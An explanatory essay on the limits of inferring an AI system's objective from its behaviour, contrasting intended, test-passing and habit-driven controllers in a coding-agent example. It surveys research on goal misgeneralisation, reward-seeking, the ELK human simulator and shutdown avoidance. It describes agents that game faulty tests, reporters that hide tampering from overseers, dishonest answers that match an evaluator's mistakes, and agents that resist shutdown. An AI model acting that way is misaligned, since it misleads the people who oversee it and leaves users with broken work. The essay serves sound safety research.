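# Why matching behaviour does not reveal an AI system's objective: outcome-pursuing, evaluator-tracking and cue-driven controllers

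## Three controllers that make the same choices

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do what its designers want for different reasons. It may choose an action because it expects the action to produce the result they want, or because it expects a good rating from whatever checks its work. It may also repeat a response that worked in similar-looking situations, without working out what the response will lead to. As long as these three processes produce the same action, a record of the system's actions does not show which one the system used. The difference starts to matter when the system meets a situation in which they would produce different actions.

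### Policies, rewards and evaluators

A *policy* is the complete rule a system follows to choose actions in different situations. For a chess program, the situations are board positions and the actions are moves. For a coding agent (an AI system that edits and runs software with little supervision), the situation is all its current input, such as a bug report, the code and the output of earlier commands, and the actions are edits, commands and finally a submission. In modern systems, a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's parameters, of which a large model has billions.

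Reinforcement learning makes those adjustments by trial and error. The system encounters a situation, takes an action and receives a number called the *reward*. The reward comes from an *evaluator*, or grader, which is the person, test suite or model whose output serves as the training signal. The training algorithm then changes the parameters to make high-reward actions more probable in similar situations and low-reward actions less probable. The *training distribution* is the set of situations the system encounters in training, together with their frequencies.

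In the simplest version of the algorithm, the change to the parameters $\theta$ after one action is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward, $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more probable. The evaluator computes the reward from what the system did, and the reward only scales the step. Some evaluators also read the system's written reasoning, but that reasoning is then another behaviour being scored. No term measures whether the system had a good reason for its action, so the update strengthens whatever computation produced the action.

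Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes this point with an agent that earns reward for picking up trash. The reward reinforces the agent's routines for recognising trash, going to it and putting it away, without installing a belief that tidy rooms are good. Turner also predicts that agents trained this way will not come to value the reward signal itself above all else. The mechanism alone does not settle whether he is right, because the update rule does not determine which routines a given training run will find and strengthen.

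Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) turn the same idea into a method of prediction in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. For any pattern of computation inside the system, they work out which actions it would choose, then trace how far those actions help the pattern keep its influence after training. On this model, two patterns that choose the same actions throughout training do equally well, whatever their aims. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model omits important things, especially what happens when a system reflects on its own motives, but still maintains that systems that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different results in use.

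### Two patches for one bug

A *controller* is whatever inside a system turns its inputs into actions. Different controllers can produce the same policy over some range of situations, just as two calculators with different circuits can give the same answers.

Suppose a coding agent has two candidate patches (small changes to a program) for a bug and must submit one of them. The evaluator is a test suite, a set of automatic checks that run the patched program and compare the results with the expected ones. The agent might contain any of these controllers:

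- The *intended controller* chooses the action it expects to bring about the outcome the designers want. It submits the patch that will work for the user.
- The *proxy-tracking controller* chooses the action it expects the evaluator to approve or reward. It submits the patch that will pass the test suite.
- The *cached controller* repeats a stored response to a familiar cue without working out what the response will bring about. It submits the patch that looks like fixes that worked before.

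Suppose an online shop's program crashes whenever it prints an invoice for a customer with no phone number. One of two candidate patches adds a check that skips the phone line if the number is missing. The other rearranges the invoice but doesn't fix the crash. All three controllers submit the first patch, because it works, passes the tests and looks familiar, since programmers often add such checks. This is an *agreeing case*, meaning that the outcome, evaluator and cue all favour the same action. Most bugs are probably like this, because people write tests to find out whether programs work, and fixes become familiar because they have worked before.

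A *conflict case* is a situation in which the three controllers don't all favour the same action. With two patches, this can happen in three ways.

A faulty test suite may reject the working patch. Suppose the bug is again the missing phone number, but the test's expected invoice wrongly has the word "None" where the number would go. The familiar check gives the user a correct invoice but fails the test, while a patch that prints "None" passes. The intended controller submits the check, and so does the cached controller, because it is the usual fix. The proxy-tracking controller submits the patch that prints "None".

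With an unusual bug, the familiar fix may neither work nor pass the tests. This time, a second process sometimes deletes the phone number between the check and the printing. Adding the check does not prevent the crash, and the patch fails a test that reproduces the collision. A rival patch that locks the customer's record until the invoice is printed prevents the crash and passes the test. The intended and proxy-tracking controllers submit the lock, while the cached controller adds its usual check.

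Weak tests can pass a familiar fix that does not work. Suppose the customer did supply a phone number and the courier needs it, but a fault in the program that imports customer records lost it. Skipping the phone line stops the crash but leaves the courier without a number to call. The suite's only test gives the printing function a record without a number and checks that an invoice comes out, so this fix passes. The rival patch repairs the import and would solve the user's problem, but it does not change the printing function, so it fails the test and only the intended controller submits it.

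| Situation | Intended controller | Proxy-tracking controller | Cached controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | familiar patch | familiar patch | familiar patch |
| Faulty test suite | familiar patch | rival patch | familiar patch |
| Unusual bug | rival patch | rival patch | familiar patch |
| Weak tests | rival patch | familiar patch | familiar patch |

Each kind of conflict makes one controller choose differently from the other two. None separates all three at once, because there are only two patches and at least two controllers must choose the same one.

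The example assumes that the controllers predict correctly and that none of them faces a tie. An intended controller with little information about colliding processes might predict that the check would work and submit it, as the cached controller does. If the weak test suite had passed both patches, the proxy-tracking controller's choice would have depended on something other than the verdict.

Conflict cases also occur outside programming. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe a simulated agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it learned that it could earn reward by following an expert agent that visited them in that order. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took the spheres in the wrong order, the learner followed it anyway and collected negative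 reward. The learner could observe the negative reward, so it is hard to describe it as tracking the evaluator's verdict. Following the other agent had become its habit or its goal, but we can't tell which from this episode alone. Shah and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations after training with correct feedback. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention two related cases: a game-playing agent that ran past the coin it earned reward for collecting, and a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

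A policy that scores well when the true goal and a proxy goal call for the same behaviour can still fail when they call for different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls game levels of the first kind "non-distinguishing" and those of the second kind "distinguishing". In two of its three games, every training method earned high reward on the non-distinguishing levels, regardless of the mixture of levels used in training. The failures appeared on the distinguishing levels, where the policies that did badly on the true goal were still capable enough to pursue the proxy.

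### Observational equivalence

Hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* on a stated set of cases when they predict the same observations in every one of those cases. Whether they are equivalent therefore depends on which cases are in the set. "This agent has an intended controller" and "this agent has a proxy-tracking controller" are equivalent on ordinary bugs and remain so if the set also includes unusual bugs, but they stop being equivalent if it includes even one faulty or weak test suite.

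Training can shape a model only through the cases it includes. Højmark and colleagues call a model a *reward-seeker* to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They point out that whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that pursues the developers' intention, so training cannot penalise the reward-seeking. For the same reason, they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, and allow that one model may attend to the grader in coding tasks and ignore it in ordinary chat.

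*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) has a formal result of this kind for systems that answer questions. If the evaluator never makes a mistake in training, the training environment fits two objectives equally well: saying what is true and saying what the evaluator believes. In a new situation where the evaluator does make mistakes, the best policy for the first objective is honest, while the best policy for the second simulates the evaluator, including its errors.

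Controllers that look equivalent when an observer records only their choices may be distinguishable when the observer records more. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, describes two question-answering agents with identical accuracy. One searches for evidence and bases its answer on it, while the other guesses from memory. An observer who sees only the accuracy figures cannot tell them apart, but one who also sees a log of their searches can. In the two-patch example, the record might contain only the submitted patches. It might also include measurements of the activity inside the network, or the time each choice took, which could reveal a cached controller if working out consequences is slow.

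The term comes from econometrics, where the same problem arose with supply and demand. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, considers a market in which an economist sees only prices and quantities. Each pair is a point where a supply curve crosses a demand curve. Koopmans imagines a prankster who blends the true supply and demand equations and presents the blend as the demand equation. If the blend slopes the right way, no number of observations will reveal the substitution. Koopmans calls two such structures "(observationally) equivalent (or indistinguishable)". A variable like rainfall helps because it shifts the supply of a crop without changing demand. If the data include rainfall, and rainfall does affect the harvest, the economist can recover the true demand curve.

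Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, extended the definition to any science that postulates a hidden structure behind its data. They also warned researchers against choosing assumptions merely because they would make the answer unique. Anyone who assumes that a well-behaved agent has the intended controller is making that mistake. More data of the same kind will not solve the problem either. Lewbel's survey *The Identification Zoo* (2018) defines something as identifiable only if unlimited data of the available type would be enough to determine it.

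Thomas Sargent used the phrase "observational equivalence" in the title of *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics*, a 1975 working paper published in a journal the following year. In *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality*, he explains that a model in which the money supply itself moves output and a model in which only unexpected changes in money do so can fit the data equally well, as long as the authorities keep to one rule for setting the money supply. Yet the models give opposite advice on whether a better rule could steady the economy. Telling them apart requires evidence from a change of rule, which serves roughly the same purpose as a conflict case in testing an AI system. Sargent and Salih Neftci found such a change in American data around 1965. The model in which money itself moves output did not stay stable across the change, while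 the surprise model narrowly survived the same test. Sargent called the evidence fragmentary. Bennett McCallum challenged the equivalence result in *On the observational inequivalence of classical and Keynesian models* (1979), and Sargent replied.

A run of matching choices by an AI system rules out only the controllers that would have chosen differently in at least one of the recorded cases. How much can we learn from matching choices about the objective behind them, and would we learn more from different cases, a fuller record of the same cases, or knowledge of which controllers training tends to build?

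## When several objectives fit the same behaviour

Suppose both patches for the invoice bug would work for the user, but only one passes the tests, and the agent submits that one. The submitted patch satisfies both "make the program work" and "pass the tests". An agent aiming only to pass the tests would have had to submit it, but an agent aiming only at a working program could just as well have submitted the other patch. Three papers define agreement between objectives, and whether these two agree in this case depends on which definition is used.

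### Three definitions of agreement

In these papers an objective, usually called a *reward function* or *utility function*, is a function that assigns a number to what happens. A policy is *optimal* for an objective if no other policy has a higher expected total. Policies can tie for best, so an objective can have more than one optimal policy.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* compares the whole sets. Take the training objective $U$, a rival objective $\tilde U$, and the collection $\mathcal{S}$ of training distributions, each of them one version of the environment. The environment is *ambiguous* between the two objectives if

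$$\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] \;=\; \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U] \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}.$$

So the objectives have to agree about every tie as well as every winner, in every version of the environment that training includes.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* asks for less. Write $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the expected total that policy $\pi$ earns in level $\theta$ under the true goal $R$, and $V^{\tilde R}$ for the same thing under a proxy goal. The level is *non-distinguishing* if

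$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \;\subseteq\; \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

Every policy that is best for the proxy must also be best for the true goal, but a policy that is best for the true goal need not be best for the proxy. The requirement runs only one way because the paper is about whether training in a level ever discourages an agent from pursuing the proxy, and it never does if all the proxy's best policies are also best for the true goal. A level is distinguishing, by a margin $C$, if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than $C$ short on the true goal. The full term is "possibly proxy $C$-distinguishing", with "possibly" included because some other policy that is best for the proxy might do no harm.

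In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) start with one trained agent, the states it visited in training and the action it chooses in each. The agent's *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which those actions are the best. Their example is CoinRun, the game in which the agent ran past the coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the set includes goals that reward reaching the coin and others that reward reaching the end.

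All three definitions can be applied to patches A and B, with a true goal that gives a score of 1 to a patch that works and a proxy that gives a score of 1 to a patch that passes. If only A works and only A passes, the goals agree under the first two definitions, and both remain in the goal set of an agent that submits A. If only A works and only B passes, the goals conflict under all three. The difficult cases are ties, where a goal gives both patches the same score.

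In the opening case, both patches work but only A passes. The true goal's best choices are A and B, while the proxy's only best choice is A. The case is not ambiguous, because these sets of choices differ, but it is non-distinguishing, because A also suits the user. Applying Krakovna and Kramar's definition requires knowing which patch the agent submitted. If it submitted A, both goals remain in the goal set. If it submitted B, only the true goal remains.

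In the reverse case, only A works but both patches pass. This case is neither ambiguous nor non-distinguishing, because an agent aiming at the verdict might submit B and leave the user with a patch that doesn't work. But if the agent submits A, both goals stay in its goal set, as long as a tie for best counts as best. That seems right, because an agent indifferent between two passing patches might well have picked A.

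Each definition suits a different question. Equality of the sets is the strictest, and a single tie breaks it, even one that gives training no way to discourage the proxy. A designer can use the one-way relation to check whether training can correct an agent that pursues the proxy, but the relation leaves out evidence in the other direction. When both patches work and only A passes, an agent that submits B is evidently not tracking the verdict, yet the case counts as non-distinguishing. The goal set suits an observer who has a record of one agent's choices. However, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the trained agent acts optimally in training, so if a real agent wanted working programs but once submitted the wrong patch by mistake, its own goal would be excluded from the set. The set also includes some useless goals. A reward of zero everywhere always belongs to it because, as The Gradient's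 *Learning from humans* explains, every policy is optimal under that reward.

None of the three definitions covers the cached controller, because they compare goals and a controller that repeats a stored response has none. We could assign it a goal, with a reward of 1 for the familiar patch and 0 for anything else, but we could do the same for any behaviour. It is simpler to compare the three controllers by their choices.

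### How many conflict cases it takes

Real agents make mistakes, so we assume that 5% of the time each controller submits the patch it would normally reject. The table gives the probability that each controller submits the patch that works for the user.

| Case type | Odd one out | Intended | Proxy-tracking | Cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | none | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Faulty test suite | proxy-tracking | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
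| Unusual bug | cached | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Weak tests | intended | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If we ignore the slips, a single two-patch conflict separates only one controller from the other two, and more cases of the same type don't help. A thousand faulty test suites would firmly establish whether the agent tracks the verdict, but they would not distinguish the intended controller from the cached one.

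Two conflict cases are enough to distinguish the three controllers if a different controller is the odd one out in each. Suppose the agent gets one task with a faulty test suite and another with an unusual bug. The intended controller submits the working patch both times. The proxy-tracking controller submits it only for the unusual bug, and the cached controller submits it only with the faulty test suite. Any other pair of the three conflict types would also work.

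A single case can distinguish all three controllers if each would submit a different patch. Suppose the import program has lost a phone number that the courier needs, and the test suite gives the printing function a record without a number and wrongly expects the word "None" on the invoice. The outcome-pursuing controller repairs the import, which works for the user but fails the test because the printing function still crashes on a record without one. The cue-driven controller adds the familiar check that skips the phone line, which neither helps the courier nor prints "None". The evaluator-tracking controller makes the function print "None", which passes the test.

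If each case offers $m$ actions, $n$ cases can produce at most $m^n$ different records. Telling three controllers apart therefore takes at least two cases with two actions each, or one case with three actions. Meeting this minimum doesn't guarantee that their records will differ. Ten thousand ordinary bugs with two actions each allow $2^{10{,}000}$ different records, but all three controllers could still produce the same one.

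### What the record is worth as evidence

With slips back in, a record no longer rules a controller out. It only makes it more or less probable, by Bayes' rule:

$$P(H_i \mid \text{record}) = \frac{P(\text{record} \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(\text{record} \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

$H_i$ is the hypothesis that the agent has controller $i$, and $P(H_i)$ is its prior probability. We start with 1/3 for each controller.

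Suppose the agent works on 10,000 ordinary bugs and submits the working patch for 9,500 of them. Under each of the three controllers, that exact sequence of choices has probability $0.95^{9500} \times 0.05^{500}$. Because this factor is the same for all three, it cancels in Bayes' rule, and each controller's probability stays at 1/3. The same would happen with any other number of slips. We can use the record to estimate how reliable the agent is on ordinary bugs, but not to tell which controller it has.

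Next, give the agent one faulty test suite and one unusual bug, and suppose it submits the working patch both times. The probabilities of this record are

- $0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.9025$ for the intended controller,
- $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$ for the proxy-tracking controller,
- $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$ for the cached controller.

They add up to 0.9975. Dividing by that total gives the intended controller a probability of about 0.905 and each of the others about 0.048. The two well-chosen cases provide evidence about which controller is at work that 10,000 cases where the controllers agree could not. If the agent behaves the same way on another such pair, the intended controller's probability rises to about 0.994.

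A single case with weak tests can raise the probability of the intended controller to the same 0.905, since $0.95/(0.95+0.05+0.05)$ is the same fraction. One case can therefore be enough if we only want to know whether the agent has the intended controller. But if the agent submits the patch that doesn't work, the probability of the intended controller falls to about 0.026 while the proxy-tracking and cached controllers tie at about 0.487, so we don't know which fault to repair.

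The most important assumption in this calculation is that the controllers slip at the same rate. Suppose an observer instead believes that intended controllers slip 4% of the time and proxy-tracking controllers 5%. A record of 10,000 ordinary bugs with 500 slips would then favour the proxy-tracking controller by more than 100,000 to one. The agreeing cases would seem very informative, but only because of the observer's belief about slip rates, which no agreeing case can check. The calculation also assumes that slips are independent. If an agent misreads one kind of log file every time, ten cases with that kind of file provide about as much evidence as one.

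The starting probabilities are another assumption, and cases where the controllers would all behave the same way don't change them. Two people who start out 98% and 2% confident that the system has the intended controller will still be 98% and 2% confident after 10,000 ordinary bug fixes.

A tester who builds conflict cases on purpose needs only two, each of a different type, but even a long record of random cases may not include them. If one case in 1,000 is a conflict case, a random sample of 3,000 contains three on average, but the probability that it contains none is $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. A sample with some conflict cases may still have only one type. If the three types are equally common, the chance that 3,000 random cases include fewer than two types is about 31%.

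*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes the same imbalance with two numbers. A share $\alpha$ of training levels is distinguishing, as is a larger share $\beta$ of the levels the agent meets after deployment. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is close to zero and $\beta$ is close to one. If $\alpha$ is 0.001 and returns run from 0 to 1, an agent that pursues the proxy in every level loses at most 0.001 in average training return. A loss that small may never be detected in an ordinary training run.

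### What ambiguity permits

The rare conflict case matters because of what the agent might do when it finally meets one. Lemma 1 of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* makes the danger exact. Call an agent *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if its policy is optimal on every one of them. Say that a rival objective $\tilde U$ *substantially diverges* from the training objective $U$ if there is some distribution on which every policy that is best for $\tilde U$ does very badly by $U$. The lemma has two conditions:

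1. Training may output any agent that is robustly capable, by the training objective, on the training distributions.
2. The environment is ambiguous, on those distributions, between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$.

If both hold, training may output an agent that misgeneralises, pursuing $\tilde U$ in some new situation to the great cost of $U$.

The proof uses an agent that always does what is best for $\tilde U$. On the training distributions, whatever is best for $\tilde U$ is also best for $U$, so this agent is robustly capable there, and by the first condition training may output it. Since $\tilde U$ substantially diverges from $U$, there is a distribution outside training on which the agent performs very badly according to $U$. In the two-patch example, an agent that aims at the verdict gets full marks as long as every training bug is ordinary. After release, it encounters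 a weak test suite and submits the patch that leaves the courier without a phone number.

The argument never uses the fact that what is best for $U$ is also best for $\tilde U$, so the one-way relation in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* would have been enough. In the opening case, both patches work and only A passes. That case does not meet the test for ambiguity, but it is no safer, because an agent that aims at the verdict gets full marks there too.

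The lemma depends mainly on its first condition. The paper calls a training strategy *indifferent* between two agents if it may output either one, "for all the developers know". So "may" in the lemma means that the developers can't rule the outcome out. If a training method produced the intended controller 999,999 times in a million but the developers had no idea that it did, the method would still count as indifferent and the lemma would still apply, just as it would if the method produced the intended controller once in a million. The lemma can't show how likely the bad result is, because its premises don't describe which of the equally good agents a real training run tends to produce.

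Other results of this kind come with the same disclaimer. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* says that it characterises the possibility of goal misgeneralisation and does not model the learning algorithm's tendencies. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) considers models that must answer in a requested format. It describes two policies that behave identically and optimally on every format in the training set. On a new format, one follows the request while the other gives the right answer in a format from the training set. The paper presents this as a fact about what the objective determines, "not a learnability claim" about any training algorithm.

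Showing that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown, rather than just possibly, requires an assumption about which goal training produces. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set. They consider an agent in a new state that can either shut down or carry on, where carrying on never leads back to any state from training. If a goal favours shutting down, we can make a new goal by swapping the reward for the shutdown state with the reward for some state that the agent could keep returning to. Neither state occurred in training, so the new goal fits the training record equally well. But it favours carrying on, because the agent can then collect the large reward repeatedly. If $n$ states would serve for the swap, at least $n$ goals favour carrying on for every one that favours shutting down. With nine such states, at least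 90% of these goals favour carrying on.

The proof also needs non-negative rewards and an agent that gives enough weight to the distant future. Its weakest assumption is that training draws goals at random, which Krakovna and Kramar list among the assumptions they want others to examine. Their 90% is a share of the goals, and it is a probability only if training is equally likely to produce each one. A training process that favoured certain kinds of goal could give a very different percentage from the same set.

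### Ambiguity that does no harm

Several objectives can fit the same behaviour, and this ambiguity is not always dangerous. Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the task of inferring the reward function behind an agent's behaviour, have studied it longest. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) call the problem degeneracy, meaning that any observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. They suggest choosing the reward function that most sharply distinguishes the observed policy from its competitors. This rule selects one reward function, but the others in the set fit the data equally well.

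As with Koopmans's supply and demand curves, more data of the same kind won't distinguish two rewards that lead to the same policy in the same environment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that such rewards generate data with the same distribution. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the observation to a 1998 paper by Russell and notes that it holds even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

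Some of these differences between rewards never matter. If one reward function pays 10 wherever another pays 1, and 0 wherever the other pays 0, they favour the same policies in every environment. A less obvious example comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Assign each state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and add the change in potential to the reward for each step:

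$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for slightly less. Add up the discounted rewards along any path. The potential that enters with a plus sign at one step leaves with a minus sign at the next, and only the potential of the starting state survives:

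$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R'(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent cannot change where it started, so every policy's total reward shifts by the same amount and the same policies remain best.

Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 1 for submitting a working patch and 0 for a broken one. It is also rewarded for changes in a potential, which is 2 once it has reproduced the crash and 0 before that and after submission. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains 2 when it reproduces the crash and loses 2 when it submits, so its total is still 1 for a working patch and 0 for a broken one. Designers add rewards like these to guide learning along the way.

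If the agent got 2 every time it reproduced the crash and never had to give the bonus back, it would do best to keep reproducing the crash and never submit anything. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a real case in which a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles because it earned reward for moving towards its destination and lost nothing for moving away. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse result. Unless we know more about the environment, any change to the reward other than rescaling and potentials may make the agent's best policy a bad one by the original reward.

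If two agents' objectives differ only by a scale factor and a potential, no conflict case can separate them, and none is needed because both objectives favour the same behaviour. "The patch works" and "the patch passes" differ in a way that does affect behaviour, since they favour different patches when the test suite is faulty.

### Ambiguity that matters in new situations

Whether an ambiguity is harmless can depend on what we want to do with the answer. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this precise. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would produce, and $g(R)$ the thing we want to work out from it, such as the best policy for some environment. The data are good enough for the purpose if

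$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

Any two rewards that fit the data equally well must then give the same answer. If $g$ is the best policy for the environment the data came from, most kinds of data meet this condition. For example, an agent that copies a good patch-writer on ordinary bugs, and is then used to fix ordinary bugs, does fine whatever its objective.

If $g$ is the best policy for a different environment, things go wrong in two ways. One is that the agent reaches states that don't appear in the data. Skalse and colleagues show that an optimal agent's recorded paths barely constrain the rewards in unvisited states. Those rewards just can't make it worthwhile to leave the visited states, since the agent didn't leave them. Krakovna and Kramar use this freedom when they swap the rewards of two states outside training.

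The other problem can arise in familiar states, when the same action starts to have different consequences. Suppose the shop posts half its invoices and emails the other half. One reward function gives 1 for every correct invoice. Another gives 3 for a correct posted invoice and −1 for a correct emailed one. A patch that fixes all the invoices averages 1 under both functions, and a patch that fixes a random half of them averages 0.5 under both, so the agent's choice between the patches can't show which function it has. If the shop then starts emailing every invoice, the first patch still averages 1 under the first function. Under the second function, it averages −1 and the other patch averages −0.5, so an agent with that function now prefers the patch that fixes only half the invoices.

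Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's consequences change in a new environment, then for any average value you choose, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment. The result requires rewards that can depend on an action's outcome. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, this particular ambiguity disappears.

But simpler rewards don't fully remove the difficulty. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies such rewards for agents that keep some randomness in their choices. In a fixed environment, behaviour determines the reward up to a potential and up to changes in cases that the policy never reaches. Because the reward can't depend on where the agent actually lands, the potential has to enter as an average over the possible next states in that environment. If the odds of those next states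 change, the terms no longer cancel, and a potential that was harmless in the old environment can alter what is best in the new one.

An agent's mistakes can also provide information about its objective. The calculation with the patches assumed a flat 5% slip rate, regardless of how much a slip would harm the user. If more harmful slips are rarer, the pattern of slips reveals how strongly the agent prefers one action to another. Skalse and colleagues find that an agent with a known pattern of this sort leaves less ambiguity about its reward than a perfect agent does. Some ambiguity remains because, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, such an agent's choices depend only on the differences in value between actions. If two rewards give action values that differ by the same amount for every action in a state, the paper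 also calls them observationally equivalent. We also have to know the pattern of mistakes in advance, because behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's mistakes from its preferences.

Changing the environment helps more. Skalse and colleagues observe that most kinds of data from a single environment share much the same ambiguity, and they suggest combining data from several environments. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the learner creates the environments itself by controlling one player in a game and varying that player's strategy to see how the other responds. It tries to recover only as much of the other player's reward as is relevant to the game. In general, no amount of data would determine the complete reward.

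It may also be possible to predict an agent's behaviour within limits without settling on one objective. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive bounds on what an agent will do in environments where nobody has observed it, assuming that a model of the world guides its choices. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that these bounds cover only proxies that stay statistically correlated with the true objective when the environment changes. Passing the tests is such a proxy as long as the tests remain reasonably good, but the correlation disappears when only the wrong patch passes a faulty or weak suite.

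## Pursuing the outcome and pursuing the evaluator's verdict

A test suite is one evaluator that can be wrong. The same problem arises more simply in a system that only answers questions. Its designers want it to report what it believes, and they train it by marking its answers. It can earn good marks either by reporting its beliefs or by predicting which answer the marker would give.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

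*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. An AI system runs the machinery. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after it is gone.

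To predict the footage after tampering, the system has to represent the tampering somehow. Christiano and his co-authors therefore add a second output, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can mark the answers reliably only if they know what happened, so the training scenes show a weak AI running the vault, with any tampering obvious. At least two reporters would get full marks on those scenes:

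- The *direct translator* takes what the predictor has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms. If the predictor represents what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether that is inside the vault.
- The *human simulator* takes only the footage and the sequence of actions, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

Suppose a stronger AI runs the vault and finds a way to tamper that nobody could spot from the footage. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. People who relied on the simulator would approve the plan.

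If the people marking the training answers make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it copies those mistakes. If they make none, the two reporters score the same, and Christiano and colleagues don't claim to know which one training would find. They want training methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject this one because it could produce the simulator.

### When the evaluator errs during training

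*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* has a theorem for each of these situations. In its model, a question is about some fact $Y$, such as whether a piece of code is correct. The agent gives an answer $D$, and the evaluator, which may be a person or a machine, forms a best guess $E$ from what it can observe. The agent earns 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise. An agent is *honest* if it gives the answer it considers most probable. It is an *evaluation simulator* if it gives the evaluator's best guess.

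Write $x$ for everything the agent observes, including the question. The evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* if, somewhere in training,

$$\arg\max_y P(E = y \mid x) \;\neq\; \arg\max_y P(Y = y \mid x).$$

In other words, the agent's observations make one answer the most likely truth and another the most likely verdict. According to Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. The argument has four steps:

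1. In a case with a learnable mistake, the most probable verdict is some answer $y_E$, while the most probable truth is a different answer $y^*$.
2. The agent earns its reward by matching the verdict, so $y_E$ has the higher expected reward.
3. A robustly capable agent gives the answer with the highest expected reward, so it answers $y_E$.
4. An agent this capable must have an accurate model of its environment, so it believes $y^*$. Its answer is therefore dishonest.

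The fourth step relies on a theorem by Richens and Everitt. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the agent's answer affects only its reward and the best policy depends on how the environment behaves.

The word "learnable" matters because random mistakes don't have this effect. Suppose that there are two possible answers, that the agent knows the true one, and that the evaluator errs with probability $\varepsilon(x)$ in cases that look like $x$. An honest agent earns $1-\varepsilon(x)$ on average. A simulator earns whichever is larger, $\varepsilon(x)$ or $1-\varepsilon(x)$, so its advantage is

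$$\max\bigl(0,\; 2\varepsilon(x) - 1\bigr).$$

If the evaluator errs at random 10% of the time, the simulator has no advantage over the honest agent on any case, because the truth is still the best prediction of the evaluator's verdict. If the evaluator instead errs only by missing every fault caused by two processes colliding, and such faults make up 10% of the training cases, its accuracy is still 90%, but the simulator scores 1 on average and the honest agent scores 0.9.

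An evaluator's overall accuracy therefore doesn't show whether training favours simulation, which also depends on what the agent can observe. Mistakes that look random to one agent may be predictable to another that knows which reviewer is on duty.

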